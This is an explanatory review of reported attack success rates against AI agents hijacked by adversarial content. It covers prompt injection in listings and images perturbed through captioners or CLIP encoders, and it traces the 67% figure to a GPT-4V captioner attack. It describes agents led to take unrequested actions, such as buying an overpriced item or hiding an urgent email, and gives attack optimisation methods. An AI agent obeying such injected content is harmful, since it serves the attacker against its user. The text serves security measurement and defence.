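# Can adversarial content break AI agents built on frontier models? Reported attack success rates on realistic tasks

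## What counts as breaking an agent, and how success is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, so that it can take actions towards a user's goal over several steps. People use agents to shop, sort mail, book travel and write code. These tasks require agents to read material from strangers, such as product listings, messages, web pages and files. Adversarial content is text or an image that an attacker places where an agent will read it, in order to change what the agent does. If the agent then pursues the attacker's goal instead of the user's, the attacker has hijacked it.

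Published attack success rates vary widely. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reported rates of up to 67% against agents built on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reported a test of coding agents in which fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Agents changed in those two years, but the two figures also measure different things, so readers need to know what each one counts before comparing them.

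### The agent loop and its weak point

An agent works in a loop. Software around the model passes it an observation, such as the text of a web page or a screenshot. The model chooses an action, such as clicking or typing, and the software carries it out in the browser. The model then receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the task ends. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark for web agents, writes the model's decision as a function M(G, oₜ, Hₜ₋₁), where G is the user's goal, oₜ is the observation at step t and Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier steps. An outsider who can write part of oₜ therefore supplies part of the input to the decision. If that text stays in the history, it is also part of the input to later decisions.

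Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a wireless mouse for under $20. The agent searches an online shop and reads a page of listings. One seller, whose mouse costs $45, has added a passage for agents to the product description, claiming that buying this mouse is a required part of the task. The agent may ignore the passage and buy a mouse within the budget. If it puts the $45 mouse in the cart instead, the seller has hijacked it.

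This can happen because the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page, including the seller's text, all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes what is likely to come next in that sequence. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this a "unified input" and attributes the weakness to the lack of separation.

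Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats anything entered in the form as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model has no place for such a barrier, because inside the model there is only ever a "next token". In his example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training a model to give it less weight than the user's words, but he thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop such attacks completely.

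The CV trick is an indirect prompt injection, an adversarial instruction hidden in material the system reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues showed that a third party could attack remotely, by leaving text on a public page that a search would retrieve or by emailing it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and sorted the possible damage into standard security categories, including data theft, fraud, intrusion and malware. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but did not establish how often they would work.

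Adversarial content includes more than instructions. For example, a seller can alter a product photo too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model misread what it shows.

### Who attacks whom

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they control and what they know. Tests of hijacking usually assume an honest user and an attacker who controls one listing, email or file. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary seller or poster on a working platform. This person can add one piece of text to their own listing, or change one image in it within a tight limit on how much any pixel value may change. They cannot change the user's request, the agent's own instructions, the model's parameters, other people's listings or the design of the site.

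In *WASP*, a benchmark for web agents, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) set similar limits and also restrict the attacker to black-box access, which covers the agent's inputs and outputs but not the model's parameters. They object to tests in which the attacker owns the whole page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can already collect visitors' card numbers without hijacking an agent. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in screenshots, considers both a seller who uploads a doctored product image and a malicious site owner who can put anything anywhere on the page. Success against an agent means more in the seller's case, because the seller controls much less of the page.

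An attacker's success depends on knowledge as well as access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which participants could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. Few real attackers know that much, so the organisers treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, a more skilled attacker with the same knowledge could exceed that bound.

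Hijacking differs from jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker. A jailbreaker words a request so that the model helps with something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing malware. A hijacked agent often does something that looks ordinary. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the adversarial content is designed to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Because that action would be acceptable if the user had asked for it, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still carry it out.

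### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack, and that choice can change the rate more than fiftyfold.

The per-attempt success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent in 40 scenarios, each with a user task, a place for the adversarial content and a goal for the attacker, and allowed 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning switched on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000, but they were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to the danger from a single hostile file, and the per-scenario rate to the danger from an attacker who can keep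 trying.

A third variant is the rate within k attempts: the chance that at least one of k tries at the same scenario succeeds. If every try has the same probability p of success, and the tries are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1% and the attacker gets k = 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that with 392 attempts it rises to 98%. They chose 392 because they found a jailbreaking study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for another, but gave the first method 392 attempts at each request and the second only one. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment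 against three-year survival under another.

The formula assumes that every scenario has the same chance of being broken and that attempts are independent. Suppose an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99. The per-attempt rate is 1%, and after a hundred tries at each scenario the share broken is still 1%, whereas the formula predicts 63%. Whenever the chances differ between scenarios, putting the average into the formula gives too high an answer. In CAISI's tests, 25 repeats raised the average success rate from 57% to only 80%, while the formula would predict practically 100%. If attempts aren't independent, the true rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts, because an attacker who learns from each failure improves the odds of the next try, while a defender who notices the failures can cut the series short.

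Testers also have to decide what counts as success. The shopping agent might open the page for the $45 mouse but then buy nothing. For every run, Evtimov and colleagues record whether the agent started on the attacker's task and whether it finished. Across the agents they tested, the attack diverted the agent in 16 to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17%. When they reviewed one agent's runs by hand, they found it clicking on unrelated elements or returning to the user's task. They call this "security by incompetence", and it protects less as agents get better at finishing tasks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest completion rate in their tests.

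Tests also differ in how hard the attacker tries. A static test replays a fixed set of attacks written beforehand. Anthropic used one with 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, and put the chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. An adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, changes the attack after seeing how the agent or its defences respond. Static tests are easy to repeat and use the same attacks on every model, but a low success rate may only mean that the attacks are out of date. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that tests should keep changing, because real adversaries tailor their methods to particular targets.

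Some tests fall in between. The attacker in Anthropic's coding test was Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had refined its attacks on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. The 0.56% therefore partly measures transfer, which is how well an attack made for one model works on another. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

A success rate may also describe either a bare model or a product with safeguards, meaning protections outside the model. Anthropic uses probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in some products adds a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking actions. With the probes on, attacks in the coding test succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and 4 of 40 scenarios. The higher figures apply to companies that build their own agents on the model without such probes. Readers have to check which version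 a developer tested, because practice varies even within one document. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are a single model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic uses one or the other depending on the test and states which.

### What makes a test realistic

A realistic test gives the agent a working site or application where its actions have effects. Both Wu and colleagues and Evtimov and colleagues built on VisualWebArena, a set of self-hosted websites on which an agent can post, buy or delete things without touching the live web. Running whole tasks this way takes time, so in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers wrote the conversation up to the attack in advance and the agent responded in a single turn. This made about 272,000 attempts feasible but left out what an agent might do earlier or later in a task.

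The adversarial content has to be somewhere an outsider could plausibly put it. Evtimov and colleagues used a copy of GitLab, a code-sharing site, on which the attacker can open an issue or post a comment but cannot create pop-ups or edit what others wrote.

A test also needs to give the user a real goal, such as buying the cheap mouse in the example from *SecureWebArena*. An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the test should also record whether the agent completes the user's task. The task must also bring the agent into contact with the attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) identifies a gap in WASP, where an agent could post a predetermined comment on an issue without reading the issue, which contained the injection. The fix was to make the correct comment depend on whether the issue mentions critical data loss. Wu and colleagues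 ensured exposure more directly, by starting each run at the point where the adversarial text or image appears. They also used only tasks that a capable agent had completed without an attack. Their rates therefore measure how often an agent goes wrong once it has met the content. The risk to a shopper is that rate multiplied by how often the shopper's agent would meet such content.

Success should be visible in the state of the environment after the run: the $45 mouse is in the cart, or the account has a new email address. The agent's own report will not do, since a successful attack may include a reassuring summary for the user. Judges who read transcripts, human or machine, make errors, and the errors can differ from one system to the next. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

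TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "success" on one system and towards "failure" on the other.

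A script that checks the final state of the site avoids most of these errors, but it doesn't show why an attack failed. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which extends WASP and measures success this way, warns that an agent may seem to resist an injection only because following it would take too much work.

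## 2024: the Carnegie Mellon tests and where the 67% figure comes from

The 67% figure is the success rate a group at Carnegie Mellon University measured for one kind of attack on one agent. The agent combined GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images as well as text, with a captioner, a smaller model that describes the pictures on a page in words. The captioner's parameters were public, so the group could alter a product photo until the captioner wrote what they wanted GPT-4V to read. When the same group attacked an agent that used the newer GPT-4o and no captioner, altered photos succeeded in 10% of tasks.

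### The 200 tasks

The tests use VWA-Adv, a set of 200 adversarial tasks that Wu and colleagues built on VisualWebArena's copies of three kinds of site: classified ads, a forum modelled on Reddit and an online shop. Each task combines an ordinary user request with a trigger, the one piece of text or one image that the attacker may change. It also specifies the attacker's goal and the page on which the agent starts.

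To make each task, the Carnegie Mellon researchers drew a request from VisualWebArena and ran the best available agent on it without any attack. If the agent failed, they drew another. If it succeeded, they picked a trigger at random from the pages the agent had visited and chose a goal for the attacker from a list of templates. The attacker's goal had to have different success criteria from the user's, so that simply completing the user's request couldn't count as a successful attack.

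Wu and colleagues call some of the goals illusioning, in which the agent keeps working for the user but gets a fact wrong, such as an object's colour, its price, the number of reviews or the seller's email address. The others are goal misdirection, in which the agent does something the user didn't ask for, such as adding an item to the cart, upvoting a post, leaving a comment in a certain tone or refusing to choose a particular product.

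Strictly speaking, only misdirection is hijacking, because an agent that orders a red chair after mistaking it for a blue one is still trying to do what the user asked. But the harm can be just as real. A buyer who asks for the seller's email address and receives the attacker's may send money to the wrong person. Wu and colleagues count both kinds as successful attacks, and the difference matters when tracing the 67% figure.

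Each task has a script that checks the final state of the site and, where necessary, the agent's answer, and returns 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved and 0 if not. If the goal is to make the agent give a false email address, for example, the script has to check the answer, because nothing on the site has changed.

Two design choices raise the success rates. Excluding requests that the agent couldn't handle removes many runs in which it gets lost and achieves neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. Starting each run on the page with the trigger leaves out runs in which the agent would never have opened that page. Wu and colleagues had a good reason for the second choice, because agents take different routes through a site and comparing them means little if some never encounter the attack.

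### Adding text to a listing

In the simplest attack, which needs no mathematics, the attacker writes a passage into their own listing or post, and the agent's software passes it to the model with the rest of the page. Wu and colleagues chose wording that worked well against GPT-4V, so its success on other models depends partly on how well that wording transfers.

The researchers used gradients for both of their image attacks, but didn't try to improve the wording of the text with them. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would change a model's output. Computing one requires the model's parameters, which weren't public for any of the models that read the page text.

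### Altering an image through the captioner

An image is a grid of numbers from 0 to 255, usually three for each pixel. The attacker may change any of these numbers by at most 16, and only in one image. Researchers on adversarial images commonly treat changes this small as too slight for a person to notice. About 95% of the pixels in the agent's screenshot are unchanged.

Many web agents of the time used a captioner because it improved their performance. In the first version of the paper, from June 2024, GPT-4V completed 82% of tasks with captions and 60% without when it was not under attack. The captioner in that version was LLaVA, whose parameters anyone can download. Wu and colleagues argue that giving the attacker access to such a component is realistic because agents often run it on the user's side rather than on a company's servers.

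The attacker first decides what the caption should be. It may be an ordinary description of something else, a false claim about the price, or an instruction addressed to the agent. The attacker then looks for a change to the image that makes the captioner as likely as possible to produce that text:

maximise log p(z | x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image and δ (delta) is the change, with one number for every value in the image. The text the attacker wants is z, and p(z | x + δ) is the probability that the captioner outputs z given the altered image. A captioner generates one token at a time, so the probability of a whole caption is a product. The logarithm turns this product into a sum over the tokens, which is easier to calculate and has its maximum at the same δ. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest single change anywhere in the image, ignoring its sign, and ε (epsilon)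 is the limit on it, 16/256 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The attacker searches by gradient ascent. They compute how a slight increase in each pixel value would affect log p, move all the values a little in the direction that increases it, trim any change that exceeds the limit, and repeat from the new image. They do this on their own computer, then upload the finished picture to the listing. When an agent opens the page, its copy of the captioner turns the picture into z, and the software places z in GPT-4V's input as if it were a description of the product.

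The attack works even for text that no captioner would normally write. Wu and colleagues print twelve target texts as examples, and the captioner produced eleven of them word for word, including several long instructions. The image attack therefore becomes a prompt injection, although a person looking at the listing sees only a product photo.

When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to caption the altered images, it described them correctly in 95% of cases and never produced the attacker's text. But when the agent received the false caption along with the same image, it usually followed the caption. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on text when text and image disagree.

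### Altering an image through CLIP

Without a captioner, the attacker has no open component to target, so the third attack uses several CLIP models as stand-ins. CLIP is a family of open models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. Each has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, or lists of numbers. Training has brought the vectors of pictures and matching descriptions close together. Many models that read images contain a CLIP encoder or a similar one, so a picture that misleads several CLIP models may also mislead a closed model.

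The attacker writes two short descriptions, one of what the model should see and one of what the picture actually shows. To make a black phone look white, for example, they would be "a white cellphone" and "a black cellphone". The objective is

maximise Σᵢ [cos(Vᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁺)) − cos(Vᵢ(x + δ), Tᵢ(y⁻))] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbols x, δ and ε mean the same as before. Vᵢ is the image encoder of the i-th CLIP model and Tᵢ is its text encoder. The sum Σᵢ runs over the four models that Wu and colleagues used. The false description is y⁺ and the true one is y⁻. Cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term moves the altered picture towards the false description, and the second moves it away from the true one. The attacker again climbs the gradient within the limit, then shows the result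 to a closed model whose parameters were not used in the calculation.

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the attack matter by having GPT-4V caption altered images and counting how often the caption matched the false description in meaning. For visual properties such as colour, 71% of captions matched. The share fell to 46% without the true description in the formula, and to between 9% and 31% with one CLIP model instead of four. A change that fools one encoder often exploits a quirk of that encoder, so it is less likely to fool another than a change that fools four. Computing the change on a small copy of the image, 180 pixels across, also helped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to larger images offering more freedom to fit the quirks of the CLIP models.

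This attack mostly suits illusioning, because it can make a chair look red to the model but can't easily put an instruction into a picture. The June version gives no misdirection rates for it.

### What happened to GPT-4o

The final version of the paper reports these success rates for a basic GPT-4o agent, one without the added reflection or search that Wu and colleagues also tested:

| Attack | How the agent handled images | Success rate |
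|---|---|---|
| Text added to a listing | Captions from an open-weight captioner | 40% |
| Image altered through the captioner | Captions from an open-weight captioner | 31% |
| Image altered through CLIP | Captions written by GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| Image altered through CLIP | No captions | 10% |

These rates are shares of about 200 tasks, so chance alone can move a rate near 40% by about seven percentage points either way. The gap between 40% and 31% is therefore less certain than the gap between 31% and 10%.

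Plain text attacks succeeded most often, although they need no technical skill. They are also the easiest for a site's staff or other users to spot. For that reason, Wu and colleagues ask other researchers to pay more attention to images. A seller whose product photo contains invisible noise can plausibly deny having done anything, which is harder when a product description contains a strange passage.

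GPT-4o resisted the captioner attack much better than GPT-4V, particularly when the caption contained an instruction. In the June version, the attack achieved misdirection in 57% of tasks with GPT-4V, 45% with Claude 3 Opus, 28% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% with GPT-4o. Illusioning rates varied less, from 75% with GPT-4V to 48% with GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's low misdirection rate may be due to the instruction hierarchy, a training method OpenAI uses to teach a model to give instructions from outside sources less weight than those from the developer or user. Such training would do less against illusioning, because a false price is not an instruction.

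When the agent's own model wrote the captions, the captioner attack no longer had a target, and its illusioning rate fell to 5% or 6% on all four models. The CLIP attack was then more effective. Its illusioning rate was higher with self-written captions than with none, at 34% versus 18% on GPT-4o and 43% versus 21% on GPT-4V. Self-captioning also adds cost, because each image needs a call to an expensive model and 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten images.

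Captions barely improved GPT-4o's performance. Without an attack, it completed 74% of the tasks with the open-weight captioner, 74% with its own captions and 73% with none. Removing the captioner would therefore have blocked the most effective image attack while lowering the completion rate by about one percentage point. With GPT-4V, the drop would have been 22 percentage points, which is why the choice looked harder when Wu and colleagues began.

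A real attacker doesn't know exactly what the next user will ask, so Wu and colleagues retested images that had already worked once, keeping the same starting page but changing the user's request. The captioner attack worked again in 67 to 87% of cases, depending on the model, and the CLIP attack in 56 to 70%. An image that has worked on one customer's agent is therefore likely to work on another's if that agent also reaches the page.

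The researchers scored the June attacks on both single steps and whole runs. With captions, the attacks misled Claude 3 Opus in 70% of illusioning tasks when scored on single steps and 58% when scored on whole runs. For GPT-4V, the figures were 79% and 75%. Some agents recover before the end of a task, but the captioner attack's success rate didn't depend heavily on the measure.

### How image size and nearby text change the result

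The CLIP attack was about half as strong when the altered image was part of a full page and the agent had no separate caption for it. To find out why, Wu and colleagues built an artificial test in which they put four pictures on a blank background, altered the first, and asked the model to select the first picture that matched the attacker's false description. They varied the size of the pictures and of the whole screenshot, and ran the test with and without text about what the pictures originally showed.

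| Picture size / screenshot size (pixels) | Success without text | Success with text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 | 45% | 22% |
| 256 / 512 | 55% | 38% |

Without text, the attack's success rises steadily as the picture takes up more of the screen. Text that describes the original picture weakens the attack at every size, and cuts its success by more than half when the pictures are 128 pixels across. With text, filling more of the screen does not always help, since pictures of 256 pixels did better than pictures of 128 pixels even when they filled a smaller part of it. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a blind guess among four pictures would pick the altered one a quarter of the time.

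Wu and colleagues infer that some settings are easier to attack, such as mobile apps, which tend to have bigger pictures and less text. A shop's listing usually has a title and a description next to the photo. A seller could change all three, but in these tests the attacker controls either the text or the image.

### Tracing the 67%

The 67% figure appears in the paper's abstract, in a sentence about altering a single image to hijack agents that use black-box frontier models. The abstract that Wu and colleagues supplied for the NeurIPS 2024 conference site contains the same claim. Neither abstract mentions a captioner. The body of the paper shows that the figure comes from the captioner attack, which had a success rate of 67% on GPT-4V and 31% on GPT-4o.

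The agent combined two models, and the attack ran through the open one, while GPT-4V remained a black box. GPT-4V captioned the same images correctly, which suggests that this attack had close to zero chance of deceiving its vision directly. The abstract could easily be misread as saying that an invisible change to a photo deceives a frontier model's vision 67% of the time.

The June 2024 version contains a higher figure, 75%, for the same agent and the same attack. It also gives 43% for GPT-4V with its own captions and 21% for GPT-4V with none. All three cover illusioning only. The drop from 75% to 67% therefore doesn't mean that the attack had weakened or that OpenAI had repaired the model. Wu and colleagues appear to have combined the two kinds of goal into one rate. If about 55% of the tasks are illusioning and 45% misdirection, the June figures reproduce the final ones almost exactly:

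| Agent and attack | Illusioning, June | Misdirection, June | Combined at 55:45 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, captioner attack | 75% | 57% | 66.9% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, captioner attack | 48% | 11% | 31.4% | 31% |
| GPT-4o with its own captions, CLIP attack | 34% | counted as 0 | 18.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o without captions, CLIP attack | 18% | counted as 0 | 9.9% | 10% |

The 55:45 split is reconstructed from the published rates, but it is probably close to the truth because this single assumption fits four numbers. It also allows a fairer comparison for GPT-4V, whose 21% for illusioning without a captioner would become about 12% over all the tasks. On that estimate, the open-weight captioner accounts for most of the 67%.

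The reconstruction fits a remark in *MELON* (2025), a paper on a defence against indirect prompt injection. *MELON* excluded the VWA-Adv task set from its tests because purely image-based misdirection succeeded against GPT-4o only 1% of the time. That was too weak to be a useful challenge for a defence against attackers who give an agent a new task, which was the paper's focus.

Later writers have repeated the 67% figure without its condition. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a page's pixels achieve a 67% success rate against "visual web-browsing agents", but omits the captioner, GPT-4V and the words "up to". Chu notes at the start of the passage that attackers may have gradient access or may rely on transfer, but doesn't connect the 67% with either. A reader designing an agent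 in 2026 could conclude that two in three altered photos will succeed against it. For an agent that reads screenshots directly, the closest figure from these tests is the 10% for GPT-4o.

Even that figure is for a model from May 2024, the newest of the four. Wu and colleagues describe their attacks as well-engineered versions of existing methods and treat the results as a lower bound on the risk, so a better attack on the same model could have scored higher.

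### The same tasks on later models

There is no known rerun of the full task set on a frontier model released in 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest is *AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025), which used only the tasks with text triggers and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 2 Flash. These models also date from 2024.

Wang and colleagues randomly split the tasks into groups of 99 and 100. Wu and colleagues' handwritten text succeeded against GPT-4o in 36% of the first group and 44% of the second. The combined rate of 40% matches the original result, so a second team has in effect confirmed it. The same text succeeded in 47% and 51% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49% and 50% with Gemini 2 Flash, and 8% and 29% with GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini gap is wide for two random halves of one task set, so small differences between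 models may not be meaningful.

They then had a program rewrite the text repeatedly, keeping the versions that worked best against GPT-4o. Five of the resulting texts raised the success rate to about 60% on GPT-4o and to 67% on Gemini 2 Flash, a figure unrelated to the earlier 67%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they did worse than the handwritten text, succeeding 31% of the time compared with 42%. A scenario probably counted as broken if any of the five texts worked, since a companion test in the same paper used that rule for its tasks. The 40% for handwritten text was well below what a more persistent attacker could achieve on the same model.

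The image attacks did less well in a second test. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt them for their own set of 2,250 tasks and older open-weight models. They counted a success only when the browser clicked on the attacker's item. On VisualWebArena's shop, where the agent had a captioner, the attack succeeded 8.9% or 9.3% of the time, depending on how the agent received the page. On public websites, where two other agents worked without a captioner, it succeeded 14.5% and 15.6% of the time. Success on those websites fell to between 0 and 5.5% when the neighbouring products or the layout differed from those on the page the attacker had used to prepare the image.

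Those low rates do not directly correct the 67% figure, because the models are different and weaker, the goal is always a click on a particular item, and Han and colleagues ran the older attack as a baseline for their own, so they had little incentive to tune it. Their own attack averaged a 91.9% success rate, but it requires the parameters of the model that makes the decisions. When they tried their images on models from another family, success dropped to between 4.5% and 23.8%. An attacker targeting a closed frontier model has to rely on that kind of transfer, and the range is close to the 10% and 19% that Wu and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

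Current models have been tested with only part of the Carnegie Mellon setup. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used VisualWebArena's agent software to test eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, against an attacker that learns from earlier runs. The attacks succeeded in 20.36% of cases on average. But the nine websites and all the tasks are new, and some of the attacks add text to the user's instruction, which Wu and colleagues did not allow their attacker to do.

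## 2024: whether reflection, search and simple defences protected the agents

By 2024, developers were adding checkers to agents. Some checkers reviewed a finished run, and others compared several possible actions before the agent took one. These checkers helped agents complete more tasks, and Wu and colleagues tested whether they also stopped attacks. They ran GPT-4o on their adversarial tasks, using photos altered to mislead the captioner. A checker that received accurate captions lowered the attack success rate from 31% to about 25%. When the checker received the same false captions as the agent, the rate rose to 36% or 38%, depending on the type of agent.

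### The agent as a graph

Wu and colleagues draw an agent with several parts as a graph to follow an attack through it. The first node is the web page and the last is the end of the run. The nodes between them are the agent's parts, such as the captioner, the policy model (the language model that proposes actions) and any checker. A link runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as input. Each link e has a weight λ(e) between 0 and 1, the highest attack success rate that the information on that link could cause.

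In their example, an attacker alters product photos and the captioner produces the attacker's text in 80% of tasks. The link from the captioner to the policy model then has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that acted on every false caption would do what the attacker wants in 80% of tasks. If it acts on only half of them, the link from the policy model to the end of the run has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the attack success rate for the whole agent.

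The weights show where an attack weakens. In the real captioner attack on GPT-4o, the weight was 0.92 after the captioner and 0.31 at the end. The captioner stopped almost nothing, and GPT-4o acted on about a third of the false captions. Along a single chain like this one, the weight can only fall or stay the same. A checker adds a second route from the page to the agent's actions, so it can raise the attack's final success rate as well as lower it.

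### Reflection

The reflection agent in these tests follows a design from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). After the policy model finishes a task, an evaluator, also a language model, judges whether the run met the user's request. If it didn't, the evaluator writes a short note on what went wrong, called a reflection, and the policy model reads it and tries again. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real sites, this raised a GPT-4 agent's completion rate from 15.6% to about 20%. The better evaluators agreed with the benchmark's own scripts on 74 to 82% of runs, so they made quite a few mistakes even without an attacker.

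Wu and colleagues allowed the agent two attempts at each task. They simulated an attack on either part by giving it the false caption, and otherwise gave it a true one.

When only the policy model received the false caption, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 31% of tasks, the same rate as without an evaluator. The evaluator accepted hijacked or misled runs in 18% of tasks and sent the rest back. None of its reflections helped the attacker, but the policy model still had the false caption on its second attempt, and the attack succeeded in another 7% of tasks, for a total of 25%.

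Even with honest information, the evaluator accepted more than half of the runs in which the attack had succeeded. One likely reason is that it checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and some attacks don't prevent that. For example, an agent can upvote the attacker's post and still answer the user's question.

When both parts received the false caption, the evaluator accepted bad runs in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some good runs, and in 6% of tasks it wrote reflections that pushed the policy model towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts now added 15 percentage points, for a total of 36%.

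In the last test, only the evaluator received the false caption. The attack did not affect any of the policy model's first attempts, but the evaluator rejected some of them and wrote reflections that supported the attacker's goal in 9% of tasks. The attack succeeded in 8% of tasks, so the policy model, GPT-4o, acted on nearly all of these reflections, whereas it had acted on only a third of the false captions. The comparison is based on fewer than 20 tasks, but it suggests that a policy model rarely resists misleading reflections from its own evaluator.

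### Tree search

A tree search agent considers several actions before choosing one. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024), the policy model proposes candidate actions and a value function scores the pages they lead to. The value function is a language model that reads the user's request and the screenshots so far, then rates how promising the current state is from 0 to 1. The agent continues from the best state found so far. Tree search raised GPT-4o's completion rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%. Three of this agent's designers also worked on the attack study, so they were testing their own design.

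Wu and colleagues used a small version of search that considered up to three actions, one step ahead. With an accurate caption, the value function gave higher scores to actions that suited the user's request, and the attack success rate fell from 31% to 26%. When the value function received the false caption too, it gave higher scores to the attacker's actions, and the rate rose to 38%.

When only the value function received the false caption, the rate was 8%. The caption did not push the policy model towards the attacker's action, but a search also includes actions to which the model assigns a low probability. Sometimes one of these was the action the attacker wanted, and the value function gave it a high score. A wider search would include more such actions.

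A real shop would add a problem that these rates don't measure. Koh and colleagues' agent carries out each candidate action on the site to see where it leads, then goes back. If one candidate is placing an order, the order has already gone through by the time the value function rejects it.

### How large the changes are

The table gives the attack success rates, with the change relative to the 31% for an agent without a checker.

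| Agent | Only the policy model attacked | Both attacked | Only the checker attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 25% (−19%) | 36% (+16%) | 8% |
| Tree search | 26% (−16%) | 38% (+23%) | 8% |

Wu and colleagues state the relative changes differently. The abstract says that attacking the evaluator raises the attack success rate by 15% for reflection and 20% for tree search. Both figures are possible if the researchers calculated them before rounding the rates. The introduction says that the reflection agent's rate falls by 23% with an honest evaluator and rises by 20% with an attacked one. Rounding could just about explain the 20% but not the 23%, because the unrounded rates allow a fall of at most 22%.

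The absolute changes, which are easier to interpret, range from five to seven percentage points, or 10 to 14 tasks out of 200. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that size between two separate samples of 200 tasks. But every agent faced the same tasks, which reduces the noise by an amount that depends on how many individual tasks changed outcome. The changes also go in the same direction for both types of agent, which makes the pattern more believable than any one of the four numbers.

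### Warnings, paraphrasing and checking each image

Wu and colleagues also tested defences that need no new training, but only on GPT-4o with the captioner and only against the captioner attack. The attack success rate without defences is therefore again 31%.

As a first defence, the researchers told GPT-4o to ignore any commands in the page content and to trust the images when a description disagreed with them. The agent's software already used markers to separate the page content from the user's request. The added instructions brought no improvement, and neither did a stricter version that told GPT-4o to stop as soon as it noticed a disagreement or an adversarial instruction. GPT-4o tended to believe the text when it conflicted with an image, and the instructions evidently didn't change that.

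*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes spotlighting, which means changing outside text so that the model can identify its source, and reports large reductions in attack success. A developer can put markers around the text, insert a marker throughout it, or encode the whole passage. The Carnegie Mellon tests covered only the first option, so the other two might have done better.

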